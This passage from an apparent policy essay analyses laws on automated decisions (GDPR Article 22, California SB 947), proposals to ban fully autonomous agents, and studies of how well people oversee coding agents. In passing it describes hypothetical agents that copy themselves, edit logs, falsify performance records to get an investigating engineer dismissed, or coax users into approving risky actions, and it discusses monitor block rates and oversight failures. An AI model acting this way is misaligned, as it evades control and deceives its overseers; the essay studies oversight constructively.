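The Court of Justice therefore held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives the score a "determining role". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. According to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court of Justice left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

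The judgment lets courts consider how often a system's recommendations are followed, even if a person formally makes the decision. It doesn't set a threshold. A bank that follows the score in 99% of cases is clearly covered, but one that departs from it in a fifth of cases could argue that its staff decide. The case also involved two separate companies, one that produced the score and one that acted on it. If one company does both, the more natural question is whether its staff really took part in the decision.

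### The Uber drivers

An appeal court in Amsterdam answered that question in April 2023. Uber had permanently deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud, which ended their work through the app. Software had flagged the drivers. Uber said its risk team, based in Kraków according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, then investigated each case by hand.

Uber had won in the district court. According to the law firm De Clercq, that court accepted that two employees had to agree on every deactivation and called this "meaningful human intervention". The appeal court instead found the reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister for the drivers.

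BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* recounts that the appeal court held that software alone had made the decisions about three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before deactivating his or her account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened, so it ruled for Uber on that claim.

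Uber had to show that its reviewers affected the outcome, so neither a second reviewer nor a written procedure was enough. The interview helped Uber as evidence, but Article 22 doesn't mention interviews, and a company whose reviewers worked only from files could presumably succeed too if it recorded their reasoning and the cases they rejected. EU guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, according to the summary in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023).

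Metikoš, a legal scholar in Amsterdam, criticises another part of the ruling, which held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision applies only to fully automated decisions. A company that adds a genuine reviewer can therefore avoid both the ban and the duty to explain, even if the decision relies mostly on the algorithm's output. Metikoš prefers the broader view that Austria's data protection authority took in 2020. The AI Act has since created a separate right to an explanation for many high-risk decisions.

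The Dutch data protection authority has also fined Uber nearly €825 million. According to *Automated decisions*, a notice from the French authority CNIL, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the incidents date from 2018 to 2022 and that Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations.

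### Attempts to loosen the rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a digital rights network that opposes the package, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states later dropped the change. By mid-July 2026 neither the member states nor the European Parliament had finished work on the package, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). Article 22 therefore remained unchanged.

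The UK kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU but has since loosened them. It replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. The new articles, part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, keep a general restriction on automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For most other significant decisions, companies no longer need a person to take part beforehand, but they must inform the people affected and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention afterwards.

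Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to wear down limits on delegation. The British change is consistent with that, but it is weak evidence, since a government might also loosen a rule because it thinks the rule protects few people.

### SB 947 and the duty to corroborate

The California law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), applies to an "automated decision system". It defines this as software that issues simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, which helps or replaces a person's discretionary decision and materially affects people. The definition excludes spam filters, calculators and plain databases, but it almost certainly covers an AI agent that reads an employee's messages and recommends dismissal.

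From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

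An employer that relied primarily on the system must also give the employee a separate written notice with the decision. The notice must state that the system was the primary basis for the decision and that a person reviewed and corroborated its output, and it must name a person to contact. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. Unlike the right to information in the Amsterdam ruling, this right still applies after a genuine human review.

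The duty to corroborate is the most useful part of SB 947 because it changes what happens when a reviewer does nothing. In an ordinary approval process, the recommendation goes through unless the reviewer finds a reason to stop it. Under SB 947, the employer cannot use the recommendation unless the reviewer finds support for it. This gives the reviewer a reason to open the file, although a tired reviewer might still write "corroborated" on every case without checking.

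The weakness is that the statute accepts the system's own input data as corroboration. If a faulty scanner recorded an employee as absent, a reviewer who checks the scanner's records will find that they support the software's output. She can confirm in good faith that the software processed the data correctly without learning that the data were wrong.

### What legislators dropped

An earlier bill, SB 7, would have made employers tell workers in advance about the automated systems they used for employment decisions. It passed both houses of California's legislature in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it would impose notification duties on businesses that used even harmless tools. According to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026), Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 947 in February 2026 in response to the veto, and the bill requires notice only after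 a system has served as the primary basis for discipline or dismissal.

Legislators narrowed the new bill further. The version that the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) analysed in April also covered "deactivation", the platforms' term for cutting off a driver or courier. Early drafts let workers sue for damages, but legislators removed that right before the final votes. The last amendments, which LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) dates to 21 August, replaced "worker" with "employee" and took deactivation out of the main rules. They also replaced a right to a copy of twelve months of data with a right to a description. The term "deactivation" still appears in a clause on the burden of proof, apparently by mistake.

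As a result, SB 947 would not protect drivers who are independent contractors, as many ride-hailing drivers are, although a dispute over such drivers produced one of the clearest rulings on Article 22.

### One dismissal under both laws

Suppose an employee, Maria, packs orders in a warehouse. Software compares scanner records across shifts, links 40 missing parcels to her login and recommends dismissing her for theft. Her manager could respond in several ways.

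| What the manager does | Article 22 | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the software sends the dismissal letter | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Unlawful |
| Signs the letter without opening the file | Probably the same as no review | Unlawful, because nobody corroborated the output |
| Checks the scanner records, then signs | Uncertain: depends on whether she could have refused and whether the employer can show a real review | Probably lawful, with notice |
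| Interviews Maria, checks who else used the login, then decides | Outside the ban | Lawful, with notice if the software was still the primary basis |

In the second row, a signature alone satisfies neither law. Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises employers, also concludes in *California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law* (2026) that rubber-stamping will not satisfy the Californian statute. In the third row, a manager can follow SB 947 and still dismiss an innocent person. If a colleague had borrowed Maria's login, the scanner records would support the accusation, and the manager might learn the truth only by asking her, which SB 947 allows but doesn't require.

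In California, a manager's signature alone could be enough if the software wasn't the primary basis for the decision. The manager might already have decided to dismiss Maria for repeated absence, with the theft report as one more item in the file. The manager would then not have to corroborate the report or give notice. Employers therefore have an incentive to describe their software as a minor input, and the statute doesn't define "primarily". Crowell & Moring expect early disputes to centre on that word. One possible test, suggested by the German court's finding in the SCHUFA case, is how often the employer departs from the system's recommendations.

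In the EU, an employer might claim an exception and skip the human signature. But it would struggle to argue that automated dismissal is necessary for an employment contract, since managers have long dismissed people without automation. Consent is also a poor basis when the employee fears losing her job if she refuses.

### Who enforces the laws

California's Labor Commissioner may investigate violations of SB 947, order temporary relief, issue citations and sue. Public prosecutors may also bring cases. The penalty is $500 per violation. Courts can also issue injunctions and award punitive damages and lawyers' fees.

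The law does not let employees sue for lost wages or emotional distress. The National Law Review notes that they can seek civil penalties on the state's behalf under another statute, the Private Attorneys General Act, but it considers the enforcement scheme too weak. A federal bill would let workers sue for actual damages or for up to $20,000 per violation, and twice that for wilful or repeated violations. The National Law Review thinks the bill is unlikely to advance.

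A $500 penalty may be a weak deterrent, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a manager takes two hours to corroborate a dismissal, at $60 an hour. Skipping the check saves $120, which is more than the expected basic penalty if the state penalises fewer than 24% of violations. A missing notice might count as a second violation, and punitive damages or legal fees could cost far more. Even so, a company that dismisses many people might treat the penalty as a modest running cost.

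The burden of proof is better designed. Once someone has shown that a system was used in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This gives employers a reason to keep records of what their reviewers examined. But employees may struggle to show that a system was used, because an employer that breaks the law may also fail to send the notice that would tell them about the software.

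The EU's fine against Uber was more than 1.6 million times a single Californian penalty, even at one dollar to the euro. This comparison makes the EU's penalties look somewhat harsher than they are, because the fine covered several years of conduct in several countries. But the possibility of a fine that size gives a large company a reason to hire real reviewers.

A collective agreement can waive SB 947 if the waiver is explicit and the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way. The law also exempts systems that an employer reasonably needs to comply with certain federal laws or contracts on aircraft development, defence, space or national security.

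### Answerable people and untouched servers

These laws help somewhat against disempowerment because they make an organisation keep someone who can examine a decision about a particular person and refuse to follow the software. SB 947 comes closer than Article 14 to requiring that human judgement shape each decision it covers, because the reviewer must find evidence rather than just have the power to intervene. The evidence on automation bias is relevant to whether people do this conscientiously.

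But the reviewer sees only the cases the software selects. If the system flags 200 employees out of 20,000, a person reviews the evidence against those 200, while the software has in effect decided that the other 19,800 need no attention. The software also shapes what counts as bad performance, which may matter more than any single dismissal. The National Law Review reports that about four in ten US workers receive their schedules or assignments from automated systems, and SB 947 does not restrict most such uses.

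Like Article 14, these laws do nothing to preserve the need for human work. If a company's directors replace fifty recruiters with an AI agent, the ban on automated dismissal doesn't apply, because software didn't make the decision.

The laws apply even less to takeover. The agent in the cloud-computing story copies itself and edits the logs. Article 22 doesn't apply because neither act is a decision about an individual's credit, job or similar interests, and SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal. Neither law limits an agent's tools and permissions or requires a way to shut it down.

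SB 947 might indirectly help protect against a misaligned agent. If an agent that also rated staff recommended dismissing the engineer who was investigating it, SB 947 would require someone to look for supporting evidence first. But if the agent could edit the performance records, the reviewer might find enough false evidence to meet the requirement.

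## The proposal not to develop fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should build agents that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", because such agents could override human control. They accept less autonomous agents, which they think offer a better balance of benefits and risks. Their limit might stop a company from giving a programming agent access to its cloud accounts and leaving it to work unsupervised, which neither the EU AI Act nor the laws on automated decisions would usually prevent.

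All four authors worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and publishes software for building agents. They propose an autonomy cap that would apply from the moment a developer builds an agent, even if nobody ever sells it. However, they make this argument in a research paper and name no penalty or authority to enforce the limit.

### Five levels of control

In an ordinary program, the developers write the steps and fix their order. Mitchell and colleagues rank AI systems by how many of those choices the model makes instead. They adapted the scale from a Hugging Face guide to smolagents, the company's library for building agents. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

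| Level | What the model decides | What people still control | Example: complaints at an online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything | Summarises a complaint for an employee |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each function works | Sends the complaint to refunds or repairs |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | What functions the program carries out | Issues a refund and sets the amount |
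| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | Finds the order, refunds it, emails the customer and checks what is left to do |
| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, and it creates and runs new code | Nothing | Writes and runs a program to fix a fault that nobody foresaw |

The proposed ban applies only to the fifth and last level. At the first four levels, developers can list every function the agent has and test each one. An agent at the fifth level can write code that adds functions not on the list.

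### A review of claims about agents

Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about what agents are and do from research, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They grouped the benefits and harms under 14 values, such as safety, privacy and efficiency. They then used reasoning, not experiments, to assess how each would change from one level of autonomy to the next.

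Some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy, such as a language model's tendency to state falsehoods convincingly. Many of these get worse as autonomy increases. An inaccurate model that can call tools may pick the wrong one, and in a multi-step agent each error leads to further errors. According to the main text, risk grows with autonomy for nine of the 14 values, including safety, security, privacy and accuracy. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), more autonomy could help or harm.

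These are judgements, and some differ between the main text and an appendix. The main text treats equity as mixed and humanlikeness as a risk that rises with autonomy, while the appendix does the reverse. Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in fully autonomous agents, yet the appendix lists complete automation of complex processes and potential breakthroughs on climate as benefits of such agents. The paper contains no accident rates by level, so its central claim remains untested.

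### Autonomy, access and stakes

Whether risk rises with autonomy depends on what else changes. A rough measure of an agent's expected damage multiplies the number of actions it takes, the chance that an action is harmful, the chance that nobody stops it, and the damage it does. With invented numbers, for 1,000 actions each:

| Agent | Harmful actions | Share that gets through | Damage from each | Expected damage |
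|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code on an isolated machine, no reviewer | 1 in 100 | 100% | $10 of wasted computing | $100 |
| Pays invoices with fixed tools, with a reviewer | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Pays invoices with fixed tools, no reviewer | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Because it has access to money, the payment agent with a reviewer does a hundred times the damage of the coding agent, although it ranks one level lower. If the bank could recall mistaken payments, most of the damage would disappear without any change in autonomy. But removing the reviewer multiplies the damage by five, so autonomy also matters when access stays the same. The payment agent's rank does not change when the reviewer is removed, because the scale is based on what the model decides within the program, and the agent is a multi-step agent with or without a reviewer.

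Two of Mitchell and colleagues' examples suggest that risk depends on what a system can access and what is at stake. They warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it, which it could do without writing new code. They also describe a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The false alarm is a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it is little evidence about agents that write code, since the computers caused it just by displaying a wrong number.

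*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) makes a parallel proposal, which has the same difficulty. It defines full autonomy as a system's ability to develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. On its three-level scale, first-level systems achieve objectives that people set, second-level systems adapt to changes in their environment, and third-level systems set objectives themselves. But Adewumi and colleagues concede that second-level autonomous weapons without oversight would be enough to threaten humanity's existence.

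The best argument for drawing the line at code is that an agent can gain new access by writing it. An agent whose only tool sends refunds can do nothing else, but one that can also write programs can search the network for passwords, probe other machines for flaws or copy itself, as the agent in the cloud-company story did. Auditors then have to secure everything the machine can reach, which is much harder than checking a list of tools.

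### A coding agent on a sealed machine

How much the ban covers depends on the phrase "beyond predefined constraints", which Mitchell and colleagues do not define. Their table of levels omits the phrase, and they classify any model that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous.

A coding agent might work on a machine with no internet connection and no passwords, with an engineer inspecting its results before copying them anywhere else. This agent is fully autonomous according to the table, but arguably not according to the wording of the ban, since the machine's limits are constraints that someone set in advance. But if any such constraint were enough, almost every agent would be exempt from the ban, because almost every agent has some limit on its permissions.

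A workable reading of the proposal would count only constraints that the agent cannot change, such as a firewall on separate hardware, and would exclude an instruction to stay offline. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers can block an agent's contact with third parties only while they control its code. This seems too pessimistic, because a firewall blocks traffic regardless of who wrote the program sending it. However, the isolation has to be effective, and in 2026 several agents under test reached real systems outside their test environments.

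### What the definition would cover today

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it was merging into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines of code in production. Anthropic calls it conservative because its method misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other software generated.

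Anthropic reported this number itself, and it sells the product in question. For comparison, Fortune (2026) cites a study in the journal *Science* which estimated that AI wrote about 29% of US Python functions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The two figures measure different things at different times, but they suggest that Anthropic is far from typical.

An agent that writes code is fully autonomous only if it also runs the code. According to Anthropic, Claude began running code in 2025, where before it had suggested lines for engineers to paste. Engineers still direct and review the work, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged.

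Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports from Anthropic's September post that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Anthropic derived the number from internal records such as Slack messages, using a six-step scale by the research organisation Epoch AI. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the top step, an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do, build and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. Anthropic says none of the work it measured has reached that step.

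So Anthropic can report that nothing it measured is fully autonomous, even though much of the same work would count as fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' table. A law that used the table's definition would ban much of what this leading AI company does every day, while a law that used Epoch's top step would, on Anthropic's figures, not yet ban any of it.

The word "supervises" could also mislead, because software does most of the monitoring on Anthropic's most-used internal agent platform. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working there at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 21,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. People also review code and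 results, so they see more of the agents' work than those 50 transcripts.

The ban would reduce takeover risk more directly than the laws do, because it targets agents that could build their own means of escape. It would do little about disempowerment outside software and research, because Mitchell and colleagues would still allow agents with fixed tools to reject job applicants, choose suppliers and set prices.

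### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* bases its scale on the user's role. At the highest level, the user is an observer who can only read the agent's logs and press an emergency off-switch. Applying the definitions to three agents shows how much the definitions differ.

| Agent | Mitchell and colleagues | *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Adewumi and colleagues |
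|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code on a sealed machine; an engineer approves each release | Fully autonomous by the table, doubtful by the wording of the ban | User as approver | Not fully autonomous |
| Writes and runs code with cloud access; the user can only watch or switch it off | Fully autonomous | User as observer, the top level | Fully autonomous only if it develops its own objectives |
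| Pays invoices with fixed tools; the user can only watch or switch it off | Multi-step agent, so allowed | User as observer, the top level | Fully autonomous only if it develops its own objectives |

The Knight Institute essay accepts that the risks of agents at its top level of autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but it does not call for a ban. It allows that such agents may be justified in a closed environment, or where the material is so complex that human intervention would introduce errors.

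Its main proposal is the autonomy certificate, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. An outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would run its own tests and then issue the certificate or ask for changes. If the developer later gave a certified coding agent a tool for editing the customer database, the certificate would lapse until the body retested the agent.

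Tying the certificate to tools and environment is clearly better than drawing a single line at code, because the assessment then covers what the agent can access. The proposed test is weaker. The examiner first has the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as a top-level agent. Otherwise the examiner repeats the tasks with increasing help from a user until the agent succeeds, and assigns a level based on the help it needed. An agent could therefore earn a low level because its developer built in firm approval steps or because it is not very good at the tasks. In the second case, a better model could raise the agent's autonomy without anyone deciding to raise it.

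Certificates also depend on how meaningful user approval is. According to the essay, an agent that can do something dangerous after one click from a user may be about as risky as one that needs no click. The essay leaves open how to prevent rubber-stamping and how to detect a misaligned agent that gradually persuades an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. Mitchell's group addressed the overseer's role in a 2026 paper.

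### An AI that answers but does not act

A more radical alternative is to build powerful AI systems that are not agents at all. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, proposed this in 2025 with a separate group of co-authors in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their proposed system, "Scientist AI", would have one part that generates theories to explain observations about the world and another that uses those theories to answer questions. It would give probabilities to express uncertainty when several theories fit the evidence. The system is meant to have no goals of its own, so it would have nothing to gain from deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

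Scientist AI could help researchers form and test hypotheses. It could also act as a guardrail for ordinary agents. Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete a set of backups. If Scientist AI estimates a 3% chance of serious harm and the company has set the limit at 0.1%, the software blocks the deletion.

Mitchell and colleagues restrict what a model may control, whereas Bengio's group tries to remove the goals that would make control dangerous. If this works, it would address the source of takeover risk, and people could use very capable systems without having to anticipate their actions. But the 2025 paper is a research plan, and it may be difficult to train a system to predict the world without also giving it something like goals. A user could also turn such a system into an agent with a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve some aim and then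 carries out that action, so the plan needs a rule about use as well as a safer design.

It offers less against disempowerment, because people could defer to its answers as completely as to an agent's decisions.

### Objections and replies

A ban would give up real benefits. Anthropic describes a project in April 2026 in which Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. In a test on an AI safety problem, agents used 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing to close 97% of the gap between a weak and a strong result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Still, these examples make it hard to maintain that agents that write and run code have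 "no clear benefit".

Mitchell and colleagues could reply that people supervised this work, so it shows the value of semi-autonomous agents. That reply works only if the ban exempts agents that run code within firm constraints, in which case the ban covers much less than the table suggests. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar argument about artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, which some hope will solve problems such as hunger or climate change. They say that people should keep some control over it if anyone builds it.

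Developers could also exploit the definition. Mitchell and colleagues describe a tool call as a model choosing a function and its inputs. If the function is "run this program" and the input is a program the model has just written, a fully autonomous agent also fits the description of a tool call, which is two levels lower. An agent that controls a web browser could likewise write and run code in an online editor without having a code tool of its own. A regulator could close this loophole by judging agents on what they can do and treating every way of running new code the same, but the rule would then cover many ordinary products.

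One objection to the ban is that some developers would ignore it, and the careful ones might fall behind. Anthropic makes this argument about a pause by a single laboratory. It thinks such a pause would change who leads without giving society much more time. The objection is serious if the ban is a voluntary norm, but weaker if it is a law covering all the leading laboratories. Even a voluntary norm might help in a narrower way, by giving engineers and customers grounds to ask why an agent needs so much freedom.

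### Agents inside the laboratories

Rules on deployment, such as those in the EU AI Act, largely do not cover the period before release, when developers may use their most capable agents internally for months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of unreleased internal AI models. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

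A ban on development would cover these agents even if no customer ever uses them. This matters for takeover risk because an agent that helps train models may be able to influence its successors, and Anthropic warns that misalignment could compound as models build later models. The ban could also conflict with AI laboratories' plans. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the company aims to build an automated AI researcher.

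A regulator could begin checking compliance by inspecting the software around the model. Inspectors would look for where the program runs code that the model wrote, then list the accounts, networks and data that code can reach. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes code inspection as inexpensive but unable to show how users and agents interact. Inspectors would therefore also need logs of what the agents did and who approved it, and interviews with the staff who run them.

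That requires access that companies have only begun to grant. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Outside evaluators can reach different conclusions from the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

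Evaluators invited by a developer also accept that developer's terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, and supports giving a public authority the legal power to see such evidence and keep it confidential.

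Even that authority could monitor only the developers it knows about. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. A fully autonomous agent is even easier to hide. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate their top level of autonomy with two instructions, one to create code and one to execute it, which anyone with a capable model can add.

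## Human approval of agents' actions in practice

A human oversight rule protects people only if the overseer can notice and correct errors. Coding agents are a good test because developers supervise them every day and the software records what they approve. Many of these agents need a developer's approval before they act, which is stricter oversight than Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires.

### The approval prompt

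Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a shop's payment page. After reading the files, the agent shows her a command and waits for her approval before running it. She can allow it, refuse it, or let the agent run commands of that kind without approval in future. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default on individual and team plans until August 2026.

To answer an approval request well, the reviewer has to know what the agent's command does and what it will affect. A request to delete a folder may look much the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of the customer records.

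According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day, and users approve 97% of them. Anthropic suspects that many users click through by reflex. When people see the same kind of prompt repeatedly, they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue.

The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a perfectly careful developer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe. Users' rejection of 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval is more informative, although some of those rejections must reflect a preference for a different design rather than an error in the plan. About 62% of users have at some point bypassed the approval prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating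 system. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

### Letting the agent run and stepping in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is above 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and next stopping.

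Anthropic interprets this as experienced users moving from approving each step (in the loop) to watching and intervening (on the loop). This is plausible, but people's reasons for interrupting are only weak evidence that they catch dangerous actions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was specifically that the agent was about to do something dangerous. People who reach 750 sessions also aren't a random sample of those who start, since many who distrusted the agent have probably stopped using it.

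Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. One likely explanation for the difference is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are probably too high, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and found that it sometimes misclassified actions with no human involvement as having some.

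Anthropic concludes that governments should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow work down without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its criticism of blanket approval seems right. Its data don't establish that watching agents and interrupting them when needed works better, since they don't include how many dangerous actions the people watching missed.

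### How experienced developers review

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them daily. The researchers and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft.

The developers put much of their effort into preparation before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, agreed a plan with it and split the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that small tasks made watching seem unnecessary, so the finding may not apply to agents that run for hours. One developer who did notice mistakes midway would stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again, having found that it rarely recovered.

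Most of the review came afterwards, and developers relied on four shortcuts:

- they treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done;
- they took passing tests as proof that the code was correct;
- they skimmed the agent's output, explanations and summaries for anything odd;
- they trusted the agent in areas they didn't know, such as an unfamiliar code library.

These shortcuts save time and are often reasonable, but they depend on material the agent can influence. The agent helps write the plan, often writes the tests, and writes the summary. If it departs from the plan and omits this from the summary, a developer who reads only those two documents will approve the work. One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents don't make the same mistakes.

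Some developers were stricter. One read and approved every line in serious projects, because colleagues needed to know exactly how the code worked. But developers found agents' code harder to check than their own. One spent quite a while working out how to change something as small as a font size. They also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, in case the agent had altered something else.

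*Hedwig* (2026), which proposes adjustable autonomy for coding agents, includes a survey of 21 experienced users. Thirteen feared subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 feared losing their understanding of their own code. Eleven preferred to check in at key milestones, and two others preferred to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

### Experiments on human overseers

Interviews can show how people review agents' actions but not how much they miss, so Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", an automated check that reviews each action in place of a person.

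The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937, or 89%. The full breakdown follows from the totals that Anthropic published:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

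Testers also became less attentive, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. For the firm whose agent takes 10,000 actions a month, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions would lower the monthly chance that at least one gets through from 63% to 58%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer protecting her company's database. Anthropic also used the study to justify making auto mode the default. Anthropic doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Still, even if real developers were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would approve most dangerous commands.

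Oversight can fail in ways other than automation bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. One group had no AI advice, another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

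Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they had favoured women over men. The fair AI removed this gap, while the generic AI reversed it and also led to discrimination against Italians. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the AI.

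Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice. Participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in its summary of the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This raises doubts about Article 14's treatment of the power to override a system as a safeguard.

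People may follow biased advice more closely when they have little else to base a decision on. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five job candidates to interview, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Four candidates had equal credentials, and participants' choices reflected the bias in the recommendations.

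Overseers sometimes improve outcomes. An article in The Parliament Magazine cites child welfare experts who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice, and drivers who took over when their autonomous car was getting into danger. Both groups could probably see something the software had missed, such as a family's circumstances or an obstacle in the road. But in an experiment reported in the same article, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

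### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

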